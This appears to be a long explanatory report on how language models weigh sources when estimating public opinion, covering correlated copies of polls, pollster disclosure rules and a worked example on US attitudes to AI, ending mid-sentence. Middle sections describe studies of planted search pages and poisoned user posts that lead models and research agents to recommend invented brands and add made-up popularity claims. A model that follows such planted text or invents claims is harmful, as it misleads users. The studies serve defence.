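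The correlation, r, is between the documents' errors, not their answers. Two good polls may agree only because both are close to the truth. Ten accurate news stories about one poll have r = 1, because any error in the poll appears in all ten. Polls from ten different firms have an r somewhere between 0 and 1, since the same kinds of people may refuse to answer all of them. If each poll is typically off by 3 points and r is 0.5, the average of the ten will typically be off by 2.2 points. If their errors were independent, it would typically be off by 0.9.

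Copies can also make an estimate worse. Suppose nine pages report one poll and a tenth page reports another poll of equal quality. Averaging the two polls gives an estimate as precise as one from two independent polls. Averaging the ten pages gives the first poll nine times the weight of the second, so the estimate is only as precise as one from 1.2 independent polls.

A model can avoid this only if it knows which pages share a poll. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) prove in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that text alone cannot always show whether pages share a poll, because the same words can come from one origin or several. Two articles that say "a recent poll found 58% support" may describe one poll or two. The pollster's name and the interview dates would usually show which.

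Liu and colleagues also point out that sources can depend on each other for some claims but not others. Two newspapers might take their national figure from the same survey but each interview different local voters. They would then count as one source on national opinion but two on what local voters said.

### Telling a model to count each source once

An obvious remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues tested this in late October 2026 on 2,976 puzzles with exact answers. Each puzzle had a hidden yes-or-no fact and two sources that made three reports each. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The prompt gave this accuracy, the probability of a "yes" before any reports, the source of each report, and how strongly errors in reports from the same source were correlated.

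Suppose the starting probability of a yes is 50% and the only evidence is three reports from one source, all saying yes. If the reports' errors are independent, the probability of a yes rises to 86%. If the reports are copies, it rises to 65%, the same as for a single report. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, it rises to 74%.

Without any special instruction, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right probability in all but one or two of the puzzles. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, overcounted, giving three copies the weight of 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna undercounted, repeating the starting probability in about half of its answers.

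The instruction told each model to use only the earliest report from each source. The table gives the root-mean-square error in the models' stated probabilities, in percentage points:

| Correlation between one source's reports | Haiku, no instruction | Haiku, told to count once | Opus and Sol, told to count once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 12 | 21 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 11 | 11 |
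| 1 (copies) | 18 | 3 | 0 |

The instruction nearly eliminated Haiku's error on copies. It made Opus and Sol less accurate whenever the reports contained separate information, because both followed it closely and discarded good evidence. Luna followed it poorly, but its error on independent reports still fell slightly, from 28 points to 25.

A model should count a poll once, however many news stories report it. A firm's July and September polls share a method, and probably some errors, but the model should count both because each has its own interviews.

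Shao and colleagues also tried a softer note, telling models that copies add nothing but other reports from the same source may add something. The note did almost no harm to any of these four models, but it removed only about 9% of Haiku's squared error on copies, compared with 97% for the count-once instruction.

Opus and Sol had near-perfect scores only when the prompt gave the dependence in numbers. When the dependence was described only in words, Opus matched the exact answer in 32% of puzzles and Sol in 44%. Some of those misses were unavoidable because the prompt no longer contained enough information to calculate the answer. Search results contain even less, since no web page includes a measure of how closely its errors match another page's.

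### Why the studies disagree

The way evidence was presented mattered much more in one study than in another. Shao and colleagues listed the six reports under source headings and found almost no change in the average accuracy of their four main models. Liu and colleagues gave four small open models the same 160 words of evidence as either one record or four. Splitting passages from one document into four records raised the models' preference for the answer those passages supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. Merging passages from four separate documents into one record lowered that preference by 9 to 32 points.

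Liu and colleagues changed how many records held the evidence, whereas the headings in the other experiment left six separate reports on the page. They also used much smaller models and compared the probabilities of two prepared answers instead of asking the models for a probability. Their result still suggests a risk for search tools that cut a long page into pieces, because a small model might weigh each piece as a separate source.

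Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Ross and colleagues that seems to contradict GroupQA. In that study, copies and paraphrases hardly improved models' accuracy on questions about fictional facts, while varied documents improved it a lot. But the study measured whether helpful evidence led to correct answers, while Naphade measured whether opposing evidence reversed an answer, so repetition could be persuasive in Naphade's setting and add little accuracy in Ross's. Liu and colleagues also cite a study by Schuster and colleagues that supports the worry about repetition. It found that repetition reversed the preference for credible sources in 13 open models.

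A model may overcount copies even when it recognises them. Shao and colleagues cite research on medical evidence by Krishna and colleagues, which found that models could recognise papers from the same trial and still give them too much weight.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found an even wider gap between judging evidence and using it. They tested 12 models on problems in eight subjects. On logic puzzles, models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed answers they had correctly rejected when asked to check them. A model that can explain why a poll looks suspicious might therefore still repeat the poll's number.

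### Recommending a brand that does not exist

On 15 March 2026, China's state broadcaster showed that a commercial service could get major AI assistants to recommend a made-up product. *One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) reports that this took hours, while *GEOHUNTER* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took days. Such services call their work *generative engine optimisation*, or writing and placing text so that AI systems find and use it.

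Luo and Chen built a test called FORGE to measure how models respond to planted pages. They chose 225 real products in 15 categories and saved ten search results for a question about each one. In copies of some pages, they replaced the main brand with an invented one and left the rest of the text unchanged. They then asked 12 models for recommendations, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since replaced several of these.

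With the top three pages altered, the invented brand appeared in 43% of recommendations overall, ranging from 13% for Gemini 3 Flash to 74% for the most susceptible model. No invented brand appeared in any model's answers for 275 unaltered sets of pages. These rates apply only when the search engine has returned the planted pages, so they do not measure how often users would see such a recommendation.

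A single altered page at the top of the results was enough in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. The same page lower down had almost no effect. GroupQA also found that earlier documents had more influence, though the difference was much smaller. So for a question about opinion, a search engine's ranking could matter more than the number of good polls further down.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand three times as often as the smaller Gemini 3 Flash. Luo and Chen also ran two open models with and without step-by-step reasoning, and reasoning raised the recommendation rate by 18 points in one and 9 in the other.

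Knowledge of the subject helped models avoid recommending fake brands. They recommended the invented brand in 82% of restaurant questions but only 23% of questions about phones and computers. In general, models recommended fake brands less often in categories where different models named the same real brands when asked without search results.

Models also added claims of popularity that appeared on no page. When Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro recommended an invented screen protector, their answers included the claim that technical communities frequently recommended it. Across the test, answers that recommended a fake product used such phrases 1.5 to 11 times as often as other answers. This finding is the most relevant to public opinion because the models generated unfounded claims about what a group of people thought.

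### User posts in research reports

A *research agent* is a program that uses a language model to run many searches and write a long report with citations. Related searches often return the same pages, so running many searches does not necessarily dilute a planted post. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that sites such as Reddit and YouTube supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open research agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the same video for 11 different questions about comparing products.

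They gave the agents 176 questions on 11 topics, such as antivirus software and cancelling a subscription. Whenever a search returned a page they had chosen, their software added a short recommendation of an invented product or business to the text the agent received. Nothing changed on the live web.

The altered text reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs, depending on the agent. When it did, the final report named the invented product or business 38% to 51% of the time. Across all runs, 22% to 37% of reports named it.

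Adding a longer passage to a full discussion thread gave similar results, even though it made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved. In a separate test with 460 questions about medical supplements, 10% of reports named a compound that does not exist.

All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, so the rates may not apply to current products. Zhang and colleagues could not test commercial agents without publishing false text, so they counted those agents' citations instead. Google's research agent took 12% of its citations from user-generated sites and OpenAI's took 0.4%. A planted post would have far fewer chances to influence an agent that rarely cites such sites.

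### A promotion network outside the laboratory

Tang and colleagues studied a network that was already placing articles for paying clients. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a commercial service, then searched for other accounts that promoted the same clients in a coordinated way. They found 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms that had published about 466,000 apparent promotions, mostly for ordinary consumer goods.

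The network did not depend on human readers. Its typical account on Bilibili, one of the platforms, had nine followers. Pairs of accounts that regularly copied each other across platforms typically did so within 32 minutes. One bicycle brand appeared in 1,185 articles from 188 accounts, which a model could easily miscount as 188 opinions.

The researchers asked nine AI assistants the sort of questions buyers ask. Of the pages the answers cited, 4.5% came directly from network accounts. Counting every page that named the relevant client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages were probably genuine coverage. In a second set of 334 answers, 52% named the network's client and 68% named a leading brand that was not a client.

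These figures do not show how much the promotion helped, because some clients may be popular anyway. Clients that published more articles were no more likely to appear in answers. In FORGE, by contrast, more planted pages led to more fake recommendations. The results probably differ because Luo and Chen counted pages the model had received, whereas Tang and colleagues counted pages the network had published, and an assistant retrieves very few of those. Counting planted pages on the web is therefore a poor way to estimate the harm to answers.

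### Which defences worked

When Luo and Chen warned the models to be careful with unfamiliar brands and to look for agreement between sources, recommendations of invented brands rose by 10.5 points on average and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Luo and Chen think the warning drew the models' attention to a name that they would otherwise have passed over.

A filter that accepted a brand only if four of the ten pages mentioned it removed the fake brand in 90% of cases, but it also removed 52% to 73% of the legitimate recommendations. Wedgewood's invented polls could have passed a similar filter, because several aggregators listed them.

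Luo and Chen reordered the search results without discarding any, putting edited pages such as news sites first and user posts last. This lowered the rate of fake recommendations in all six open models tested, from 50% to 42% overall, but most of the fake recommendations remained.

Zhang and colleagues blocked user-generated sites in one research agent. This keeps the agent from reading posts planted on those sites, and the automated quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. They caution that the score may not capture the value of people's first-hand experience. Losing those accounts should matter less for questions about public opinion, because user posts are a poor measure of it. But blocking these sites would not remove a fake poll from an aggregator's table.

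Software that detects unnatural writing did not help because the planted text was more fluent than genuine posts. Filtering out odd wording would have removed more real posts than fake ones.

Another approach is to limit how much repetition can achieve. Hou, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *ANTIDOTE*, extracted specific claims from product reviews, such as "the battery lasts two days", and counted each distinct claim once. They tested this on products that a model had ranked last, after adding invented claims to some or all of their reviews. The figures show how many places those products rose:

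| Share of reviews altered | GPT-5.5, no defence | GPT-5.5, each claim counted once |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13 | 10 |
| 60% | 28 | 13 |
| 100% | 40 | 14 |

The defence removed most of the benefit of adding more fake reviews, but a few fake reviews still moved a product up by ten places. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the defence does not check whether a claim is true. It worked better against vague praise, which it discards, so adding such praise to every review moved a product up by only two places.

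### From recommendations to estimates of opinion

None of these experiments had a model estimate public opinion. GroupQA used disputed questions of fact, Shao and colleagues used puzzles, and the planted-text tests used requests for recommendations. Applying their results to such estimates is an inference, and some parts of it are safer than others.

Planted figures probably reach answers about opinion, because chatbots repeated Wedgewood's polls hundreds of times. Fake figures may also be most effective where a model has little information, as in FORGE. A model trained on hundreds of reports on presidential approval can compare a strange figure with them, but it may have nothing comparable for a state primary or a new local tax.

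The inference is weaker for the size of the effect, because a recommendation either names the invented brand or does not, while an estimate of opinion can be slightly or very wrong. Copies of a poll are also easier to recognise than reworded arguments, because a poll comes with a firm, dates and a sample size. GroupQA removed this kind of information, so its results may overstate the problem for polls.

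Counting each claim once does not suit questions about opinion because it loses the number of people on each side, as removing form letters from the net neutrality comments does. A model should count a poll once, no matter how many pages report it, but keep every respondent within the poll.

Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a model one page that reports a real poll with 42% support and one, three or nine pages that report the same invented poll with 60%. A model that averaged the pages would estimate 51%, 55.5% and 58.2%. A model that averaged the polls would estimate 51% each time, which is still nine points too high because it would be treating the invented poll as real.

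## Written rules for reporting public opinion

A model that has counted each poll once still has to decide how much to tell the user about a figure's source and reliability. Pollsters have detailed rules about this for people who publish surveys. AI developers publish rules on honesty and sources for their models, but these are much more general.

### What a pollster must disclose

AAPOR's members amended the association's code of ethics in June 2026. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires pollsters to disclose 12 items as soon as they release results:

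| What the pollster discloses | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| Type of data collection | Whether this was a survey at all, or an analysis of posts, for example |
| Sponsor and research firm | Who paid, and what record the firm has |
| Exact wording, answer options and relevant context | Whether the result answers the question the reader has in mind |
| Population | Whether the result describes all adults, registered voters or another group |
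| Recruitment | Whether people had a known chance of selection, signed themselves up or did not exist |
| Method of contact and languages | Who would have found it hard to take part |
| Dates | Whether the result is older than some important event |
| Number of human responses, and precision | How much error chance alone could cause |
| Weighting | Whether the pollster corrected for traits such as education |
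| Quality checks and exclusions | How the pollster looked for bots, and whom it removed |
| Limitations | Which errors the pollster admits to |
| Uses of AI and human oversight | Whether software produced or coded any answers, and whether anyone checked them |

A language model can easily apply the rule on precision. A pollster with an opt-in sample may publish a margin of error only with a detailed account of the statistical model behind it. Otherwise the pollster must state that the sample was not random and that no measure of precision is available. A pollster who reports "plus or minus 3 points" for an opt-in poll without that account breaks the code. A chatbot would make the same mistake if it calculated a margin of error for an opt-in poll from the number of respondents.

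Pollsters have 30 days to supply seven further items after someone asks for them. These include the records needed to calculate a response rate and the number of people behind each subgroup result. A chatbot that has to answer in seconds can't wait for this information. Subgroup sizes matter a lot for claims about young people or minorities. If a random sample of 1,000 adults includes 150 people under 30, the margin of error is about 8 points for that group, compared with 3 for the whole sample.

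Respondent-level data, not disclosed methods, exposed Wedgewood, but AAPOR lets pollsters hold such data back for up to a year. AAPOR members promise not to cite their membership as evidence of competence, because the association doesn't certify anyone's competence. A model should not treat "AAPOR member" in a methods statement as a mark of quality.

### AAPOR's position on simulated respondents

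Under the amended code, answers that AI has generated, inferred or modelled do not come from "participants", and pollsters should not call such data a "poll" or "survey". If a study mixes simulated and human answers, the pollster must tell readers that some answers did not come from people and report how many people answered. AAPOR (2026) also decided to stop reviewing the code on a fixed five-year cycle because AI is changing the field too quickly.

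The code does not ban simulation, provided that researchers label it. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report by an AAPOR task force, ranks simulated answers as the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys, especially when they replace people completely. The task force found no consensus on whether such answers can ever stand in for human ones. It also avoids the term "synthetic samples" because simulation involves no sampling. The report presents the members' own views, not official AAPOR policy.

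The poll aggregator FiftyPlusOne announced in *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) that it would leave simulated poll results out of its tables. This protects chatbots as well as human readers, since a chatbot that retrieves a table has no other easy way to tell a simulated result from a survey.

AAPOR treats presenting invented data as a poll much more severely than publishing a labelled simulation. After Median Strategies admitted in August to faking polls, AAPOR (2026) condemned the fakes as a serious breach of ethics. The difference is more about honesty than accuracy. A labelled simulation can be less accurate than a fake poll copied from the average of real ones, but readers of the simulation know it isn't a poll.

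The code can be applied to all three ways a chatbot might produce an answer, though it was not written for chatbots. A chatbot that repeats a published poll would have to describe the poll's source and methods accurately. One that estimates a figure from memory would have to label it as AI-generated and avoid the word "poll". One that reads posts would be doing what AAPOR calls content analysis, and would have to specify which posts it read, from which site and which dates. "Of 400 posts about the bill on X between July 1 and 10, 62% were supportive" could meet that standard, but "62% of people support the bill" could not.

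### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), a public document Anthropic uses to train Claude, asks Claude to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. For public opinion, this rules out both giving a precise figure without evidence and adding a routine disclaimer that makes a good poll sound like guesswork. The document calls deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy "epistemic cowardice". Declining to give a figure on abortion because the subject is controversial would probably count, but declining because nobody has run a decent poll would not.

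In its constitution, Anthropic asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives on contested questions and be wary of promoting its own views. Claude can report that 60% of adults favour a measure without taking a side on it. But if one wording of the poll question gives 60% and another gives 45%, reporting only one result can take a side. Anthropic counts selective emphasis as a form of deception, so Claude should give both.

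OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which it revised on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this value means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. On political subjects, an earlier version had a rule against steering users with an agenda, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

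Neither the constitution nor the five values include a rule for estimating public opinion. They don't tell a model to prefer random samples, to name the pollster, or to distinguish the number of posts from the number of people. Anthropic comes closest when it lists weighing search results by reliability as a subject on which it might write separate guidelines. It may not publish some of these guidelines.

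Anthropic and OpenAI both have rules about untrusted text. Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions in search results as information, not commands. OpenAI's first Model Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, had the same rule for quoted text, attached files and tool output. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October revision with the previous version and found no fundamental change in whose instructions take priority.

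These rules would stop a chatbot from following instructions on a web page to report 70% support for a measure, but not from repeating a false number in a table, which isn't an instruction. Anthropic also asks for scepticism towards low-quality websites, but the sites that listed Wedgewood were mostly ordinary aggregators that also carried real polls. A chatbot could have repeated Wedgewood's figures, cited the table and expressed honest confidence in it without breaking any of these rules.

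### Whether hedges reduce trust

Admitting that a figure is uncertain seems to reduce people's trust in it only slightly, which may reassure developers who worry that people will distrust a good figure. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), by van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with the uncertainty given as a numerical range, in words or not at all. They noticed the uncertainty, and the small drop in their trust in the numbers and the source occurred mostly when it was given in words.

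One reason to write "between 52% and 58%" instead of "about 55%, though this is uncertain" is that the range contains more information. But the range has to be well calibrated, since a narrow range around a bad estimate could make readers more confident in an error.

The opposite worry is that people will ignore a hedge. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", participants agreed with it less often and answered more accurately, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers, though they still followed some of them. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

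A hedge is most useful if it appears when the model is likely to be wrong and not otherwise. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident without making the answers more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match each model's internal confidence, people became better at judging which answers were right.

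In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) found that highlighting how confident the AI was made people less willing to trust and share its answers, even when its confidence was high. The study was a randomised experiment with a large, nationally representative US sample. Readers may take any mention of confidence as a warning. If so, a chatbot that adds a confidence label to every poll will lower trust in Pew's results as well as an unknown firm's.

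None of these four studies asked people about public opinion. Participants can sometimes work out the right answer to a medical question for themselves, but someone who reads that 55% of adults favour a tax has almost no way to notice if the figure is wrong.

### Whether citations raise trust regardless of quality

Li and Aral also found that links and citations made people trust AI search more, even when the links and citations were wrong or invented. Similarly, in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations, some of them random. People trusted the answers more when they had citations, even random ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, though they may have been more suspicious to begin with.

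Sources can still help people avoid errors. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a model's help. They relied less on wrong answers when the model supplied sources. This fits with the other results if a citation reassures people who don't open it and gives the rest a chance to discover a mistake.

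The links to aggregators' tables reassured readers of Wedgewood's figures without giving them a way to check those figures. A citation allows a real check only if it leads to the pollster's own release, where readers can look for the 12 items on AAPOR's list. When a chatbot can find only a row in an aggregator's table, it should tell the user so.

### The dispute over withholding a figure

Suppose a user asks what share of a state's adults support a new local tax, and the model finds only a small opt-in poll and some angry posts. The model could give a rough number with a warning, or decline to give a number.

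The main argument for declining is that the number will be repeated more widely than the warning. Rothschild and colleagues' task force worried about this because AI tools that summarise surveys can strip out uncertainty and caveats. Its concern rested on expert judgement, but experimental evidence supports it. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when told to be accurate. In a comparison with summaries written by people, the odds of a sweeping generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

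Those models are now old, and scientific findings are not polls. But people drop caveats too, as when they repeated the claim that AI wrote the comments on California's clean-heat rules. Even a small loss at each step adds up. If each retelling has a 70% chance of keeping the warning, only about a third of versions will still have it after three.

The opposing argument is that declining to give a figure also has drawbacks. Askell and colleagues write that unhelpfulness is never "trivially 'safe'", and reject hedging everything and refusing when in doubt. Someone who gets no figure will still have a view of what the public thinks, and may base it on the posts, a partisan site or a guess.

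People's guesses about public opinion can be very poor. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support by nearly half* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey of 6,119 Americans about major climate policies, including a carbon tax. Between 66% and 80% of Americans supported these policies, but the average guess was 37% to 43%, at least 23 points too low. Even Verasight's simulated respondents were closer, with an average error of 14.5 points in one study.

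A rough figure can improve a reader's picture of public opinion even if the warning disappears, as long as the figure is closer to the truth than the reader's own guess. It may not be closer when the evidence is contaminated. A model that bases its estimate on posts by a loud minority could give the reader a percentage that repeats a misperception they already have.

The comparison also leaves out how other people respond to a published number. A private guess that a candidate is in single digits affects one voter, while a published poll can also sway donors and reporters, as it did in McMorrow's race. A chatbot that gives the same rough figure to thousands of people is closer to a published poll.

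The climate study is also weaker evidence against withholding than it seems. Researchers needed good polls to show that people were wrong, and nobody in this dispute thinks a model should withhold a good poll. The disagreement is about questions with only weak evidence.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from 2024, ranked a hedged right answer above no answer, and no answer above a hedged wrong one. This is sensible as a general ranking, but it doesn't settle whether a model should give an estimate, because the model doesn't know beforehand whether its answer is right. A percentage is also rarely just right or wrong. If the true figure is 49%, an estimate of 55% is close enough to show that a measure is divisive, but it wrongly suggests that the measure would pass a referendum.

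A range is harder to quote without its uncertainty than a single number followed by a caveat, though someone can still turn "30% to 60%" into "about 45%". On a question that nobody has polled, a realistic range might run from 20% to 80%. Giving a range that wide is almost the same as giving no estimate, so it would be clearer for the model to tell the user that no good poll exists and describe the most similar question that has one.

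The case for withholding a poll result is strongest for rare views and small groups, because bogus respondents distort those results most and the user's own guess might well be more accurate. The case is also strong when a model has good reason to think a poll is fake, since reporting the number with a warning would still spread it.

These experiments do not show what people do after a chatbot declines to give a figure, which is the main point in dispute. Researchers could test this by giving users who ask about public support for a measure one of three replies at random: a rough number, a range, or an explanation that no good poll exists. A day later, they could ask the same users what share of the public they think supports the measure, where else they looked, and what they told anyone who asked.

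## One question worked from search to answer

"Are Americans more worried or more hopeful about AI?" is a fairly easy question for a language model, because several pollsters with random samples asked something close to it in 2026. A careful answer still takes seven steps:

1. Decide which population, date and wording the question calls for.
2. Search for polls, looking first for random samples.
3. Trace each page to the survey behind it, and count each survey once.
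4. Compare the results of different wordings.
5. Use posts to learn people's reasons, but not to estimate shares.
6. Set a range that covers wording and other errors as well as chance.
7. Write the answer, or explain why there is no good figure.

### Fixing the question

"Americans" most naturally means adults living in the United States. Many polls cover a narrower group, such as registered voters or adult citizens. The user gave no date, so the model should assume the question is about the present, which here is early December 2026. It should look for the most recent interviews, which may not be in the most recent article.

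The wording is harder to match, because none of the random-sample surveys below asked people to choose between "worried" and "hopeful". Pew Research Center comes closest, asking whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. But people can be hopeful without being excited, so Pew's question may miss some hopeful people. When YouGov (2026) let people pick any number of words for their feelings about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned", 23% "hopeful" and 16% "excited".

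### Finding the surveys

A search might begin with *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which describes Pew Research Center's survey of February 17–23. Of 5,119 adults, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years and 16% expected a positive one. Pew reports a margin of error of 1.6 points and a cumulative response rate of 3%, and warns that question wording can add further error.

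The model should keep looking, because the interviews in this report were almost four months old when it came out on June 17. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) has newer results, from June 22–28, including answers to the question about concern and excitement.

Four other organisations published suitable surveys: Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and a poll by ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos (2026). Quinnipiac telephones random numbers, and the others use randomly recruited panels. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares surveys from all five organisations and lists their dates, sizes and methods, so it is a good guide to the originals but not a further survey.

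### Fourteen pages and three surveys

A search on this question can easily return 14 pages that rest on only three surveys. Six of the pages are about the October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos. One is the pollster's own table of results, and another is ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Two radio stations' websites reprinted that story. One is WOND Radio's, and the other lists the story under the name of its reporter, Guskin. Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) quotes two sentences from the story, and News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) is a rewrite tagged "ai-assisted".

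Another five pages are about Pew's June survey. Pew published the results, a methodology and an article, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). SSRS, the firm that did the interviewing, repeated Pew's summary, and TechSpot (2026) covered the survey as news. The last three pages are Quinnipiac's March release, Bloomberg's story *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) and a reprint of that story in Malaysia's The Star.

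Going back to the original sources also corrects mistakes. Quinnipiac found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55% in a year. Bloomberg called this "an 11% increase", but the rise was 11 percentage points, or 25%. The Star printed the same mistake, and a shared mistake is a good sign that two pages have the same origin. ABC News reported that 34% saw "a big chance" of AI making everyday tasks easier. WOAI reported that only a third think it will, which counts people who saw a moderate chance as doubters.

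A model can also get dates wrong. The blog post *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (May 23, 2026) quotes a Pew survey "conducted in June" that found 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats more concerned than excited. The survey must be from June 2025 or earlier. In June 2026, according to Roser, the figures were 49% and 56%, so a model that misdated the post would miss a gap between the parties.

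### How far wording moves the result

The table uses Quinnipiac University's newer survey, released on September 30, instead of the one from March. The last column leaves out everyone who did not take a side.

| Survey | Question | Negative | Equal or both | Positive | Negative share of those taking a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 31% | 16% | 71% |
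| Gallup, May | More harm or more good | 39% | 52% | 9% | 81% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Effect on the US over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% | 68% |
| Pew Research Center, June | More concerned or more excited | 52% | 37% | 9% | 85% |
| Quinnipiac University, September | More harm or more good in daily life | 53% | Not offered | 34% | 61% |
| ABC News, October | Bad or good for society | 57% | Not offered | 42% | 58% |

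The negative share ranges from 39% to 57% and the positive share from 9% to 42%. Careless polling probably doesn't explain these ranges, because good polls agree closely when their questions are similar. Gottfried and colleagues found that 63% of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly. Seven months later, Labow (2026) reported 64% in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, based on a different pollster's random sample. Pew found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and Quinnipiac found 70%.

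Offering a middle answer makes a large difference. Gallup and Quinnipiac both asked about harm and good, but only Gallup offered "equal", and 52% chose it. Quinnipiac's March result was 55% harm, 34% good and 11% no opinion. If the questions had otherwise been identical, Gallup's 52% would have split without that option into 16 points for harm, 25 for good and 11 for no opinion. The comparison is imperfect because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac about daily life.

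Middle answers don't always draw from the same side, so a model can't correct for them by assuming that they do. In early March, YouGov offered "equally positive and negative" as an effect on society, and found 47% negative and 16% positive. A few weeks later it offered "neither positive nor negative" instead and changed some of the other labels. The negative share was 46%, but the positive share had almost doubled to 31%.

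Questions about benefits and risks show the reverse. In Verasight's *No clear majority of Americans say AI's benefits outweigh its risks* (2026), 35% agreed that the benefits outweigh the risks, 37% disagreed and 27% did neither. In an NBC News poll of registered voters, reported by The Washington Times (2026), 34% said the benefits outweigh the costs and 57% said the opposite. The positive shares differ by one point and the negative shares by 20.

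The subject of the question can change which answer is more common. In the October poll, 57% called AI bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally and 49% bad. Annenberg found that 57% expected a positive effect on medical research and 16% a negative one, while 6% expected a positive effect on privacy and 69% a negative one.

People can also be worried and hopeful at the same time. When Quinnipiac asked about each feeling separately in March, 80% of adults were at least somewhat concerned and 35% were at least somewhat excited. Those figures add up to 115%, so at least 15% were both.

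### What forum posts can add

Posts can suggest why people are worried. Quinnipiac gave opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A forum might turn up a reason the pollster did not list, such as the loss of farmland. Posts also show the words people use, which helps a model search for polls and helps pollsters write questions.

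A single post can show that a view exists if a real person wrote it. A named farmer in a local newspaper is therefore better evidence that a view exists than 500 anonymous accounts are.

Posts cannot show how common any of this is, even on a forum with no fake ones. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users of AI were evenly split on its effect on the country, with 29% positive and 29% negative. Among people who had not used AI in the past month, 9% were positive and 54% negative. If heavy users write most of the posts on a forum about AI, those posts could be evenly split in a country where pessimists outnumber optimists two to one.

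### Choosing a range

Pew's margin of 1.8 points around 52% gives a range of about 50% to 54%. That range accounts only for sampling error, and it applies to one question asked in one week of June.

Good election polls typically miss a vote share by about two points, so a 90% range should extend about four points each way. Opinion may also have moved since June, though probably not by much, because Pew's figure has stayed between 50% and 52% since 2023. Allowing two points for that and combining the two errors (√(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5) gives a range of about 47% to 57%, which is reasonable for how all US adults would answer Pew's question in December.

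The user's question differs from those in the six surveys, where the negative share ranged from 39% to 57% depending on the wording. Widening that range by four points at each end for ordinary survey error gives roughly 35% to 60%. This range is a judgement with no exact confidence level, because the six questions are not a random sample of possible wordings. It applies only to questions that ask people to weigh bad against good. Asking "How concerned are you?" would produce a much higher figure, as it did in Quinnipiac's survey (80%).

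The agreement among the surveys does not justify a narrower range, because they share some errors. If the correlation between those errors were 0.5, six surveys would provide less information than two independent ones. For example, people who avoid technology may also avoid online panels. In Annenberg's data, 21% of adults had not used AI in the past month. If the true share were 30%, the negative figure would rise only from 39% to about 41%, so this error is small compared with the effect of wording.

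The same method gives a range of about 5% to 46% for the positive share, which overlaps with the range for the negative share. But the negative side led in all six surveys, by 15 to 43 points. Surveys with a high positive share also had a high negative one, so the overlap doesn't mean that either side could be ahead. To erase the smallest lead, a survey would have to be wrong by 7.5 points on each share, and good polls are rarely that far off.

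### A poor answer and a good one

A careless model might write:

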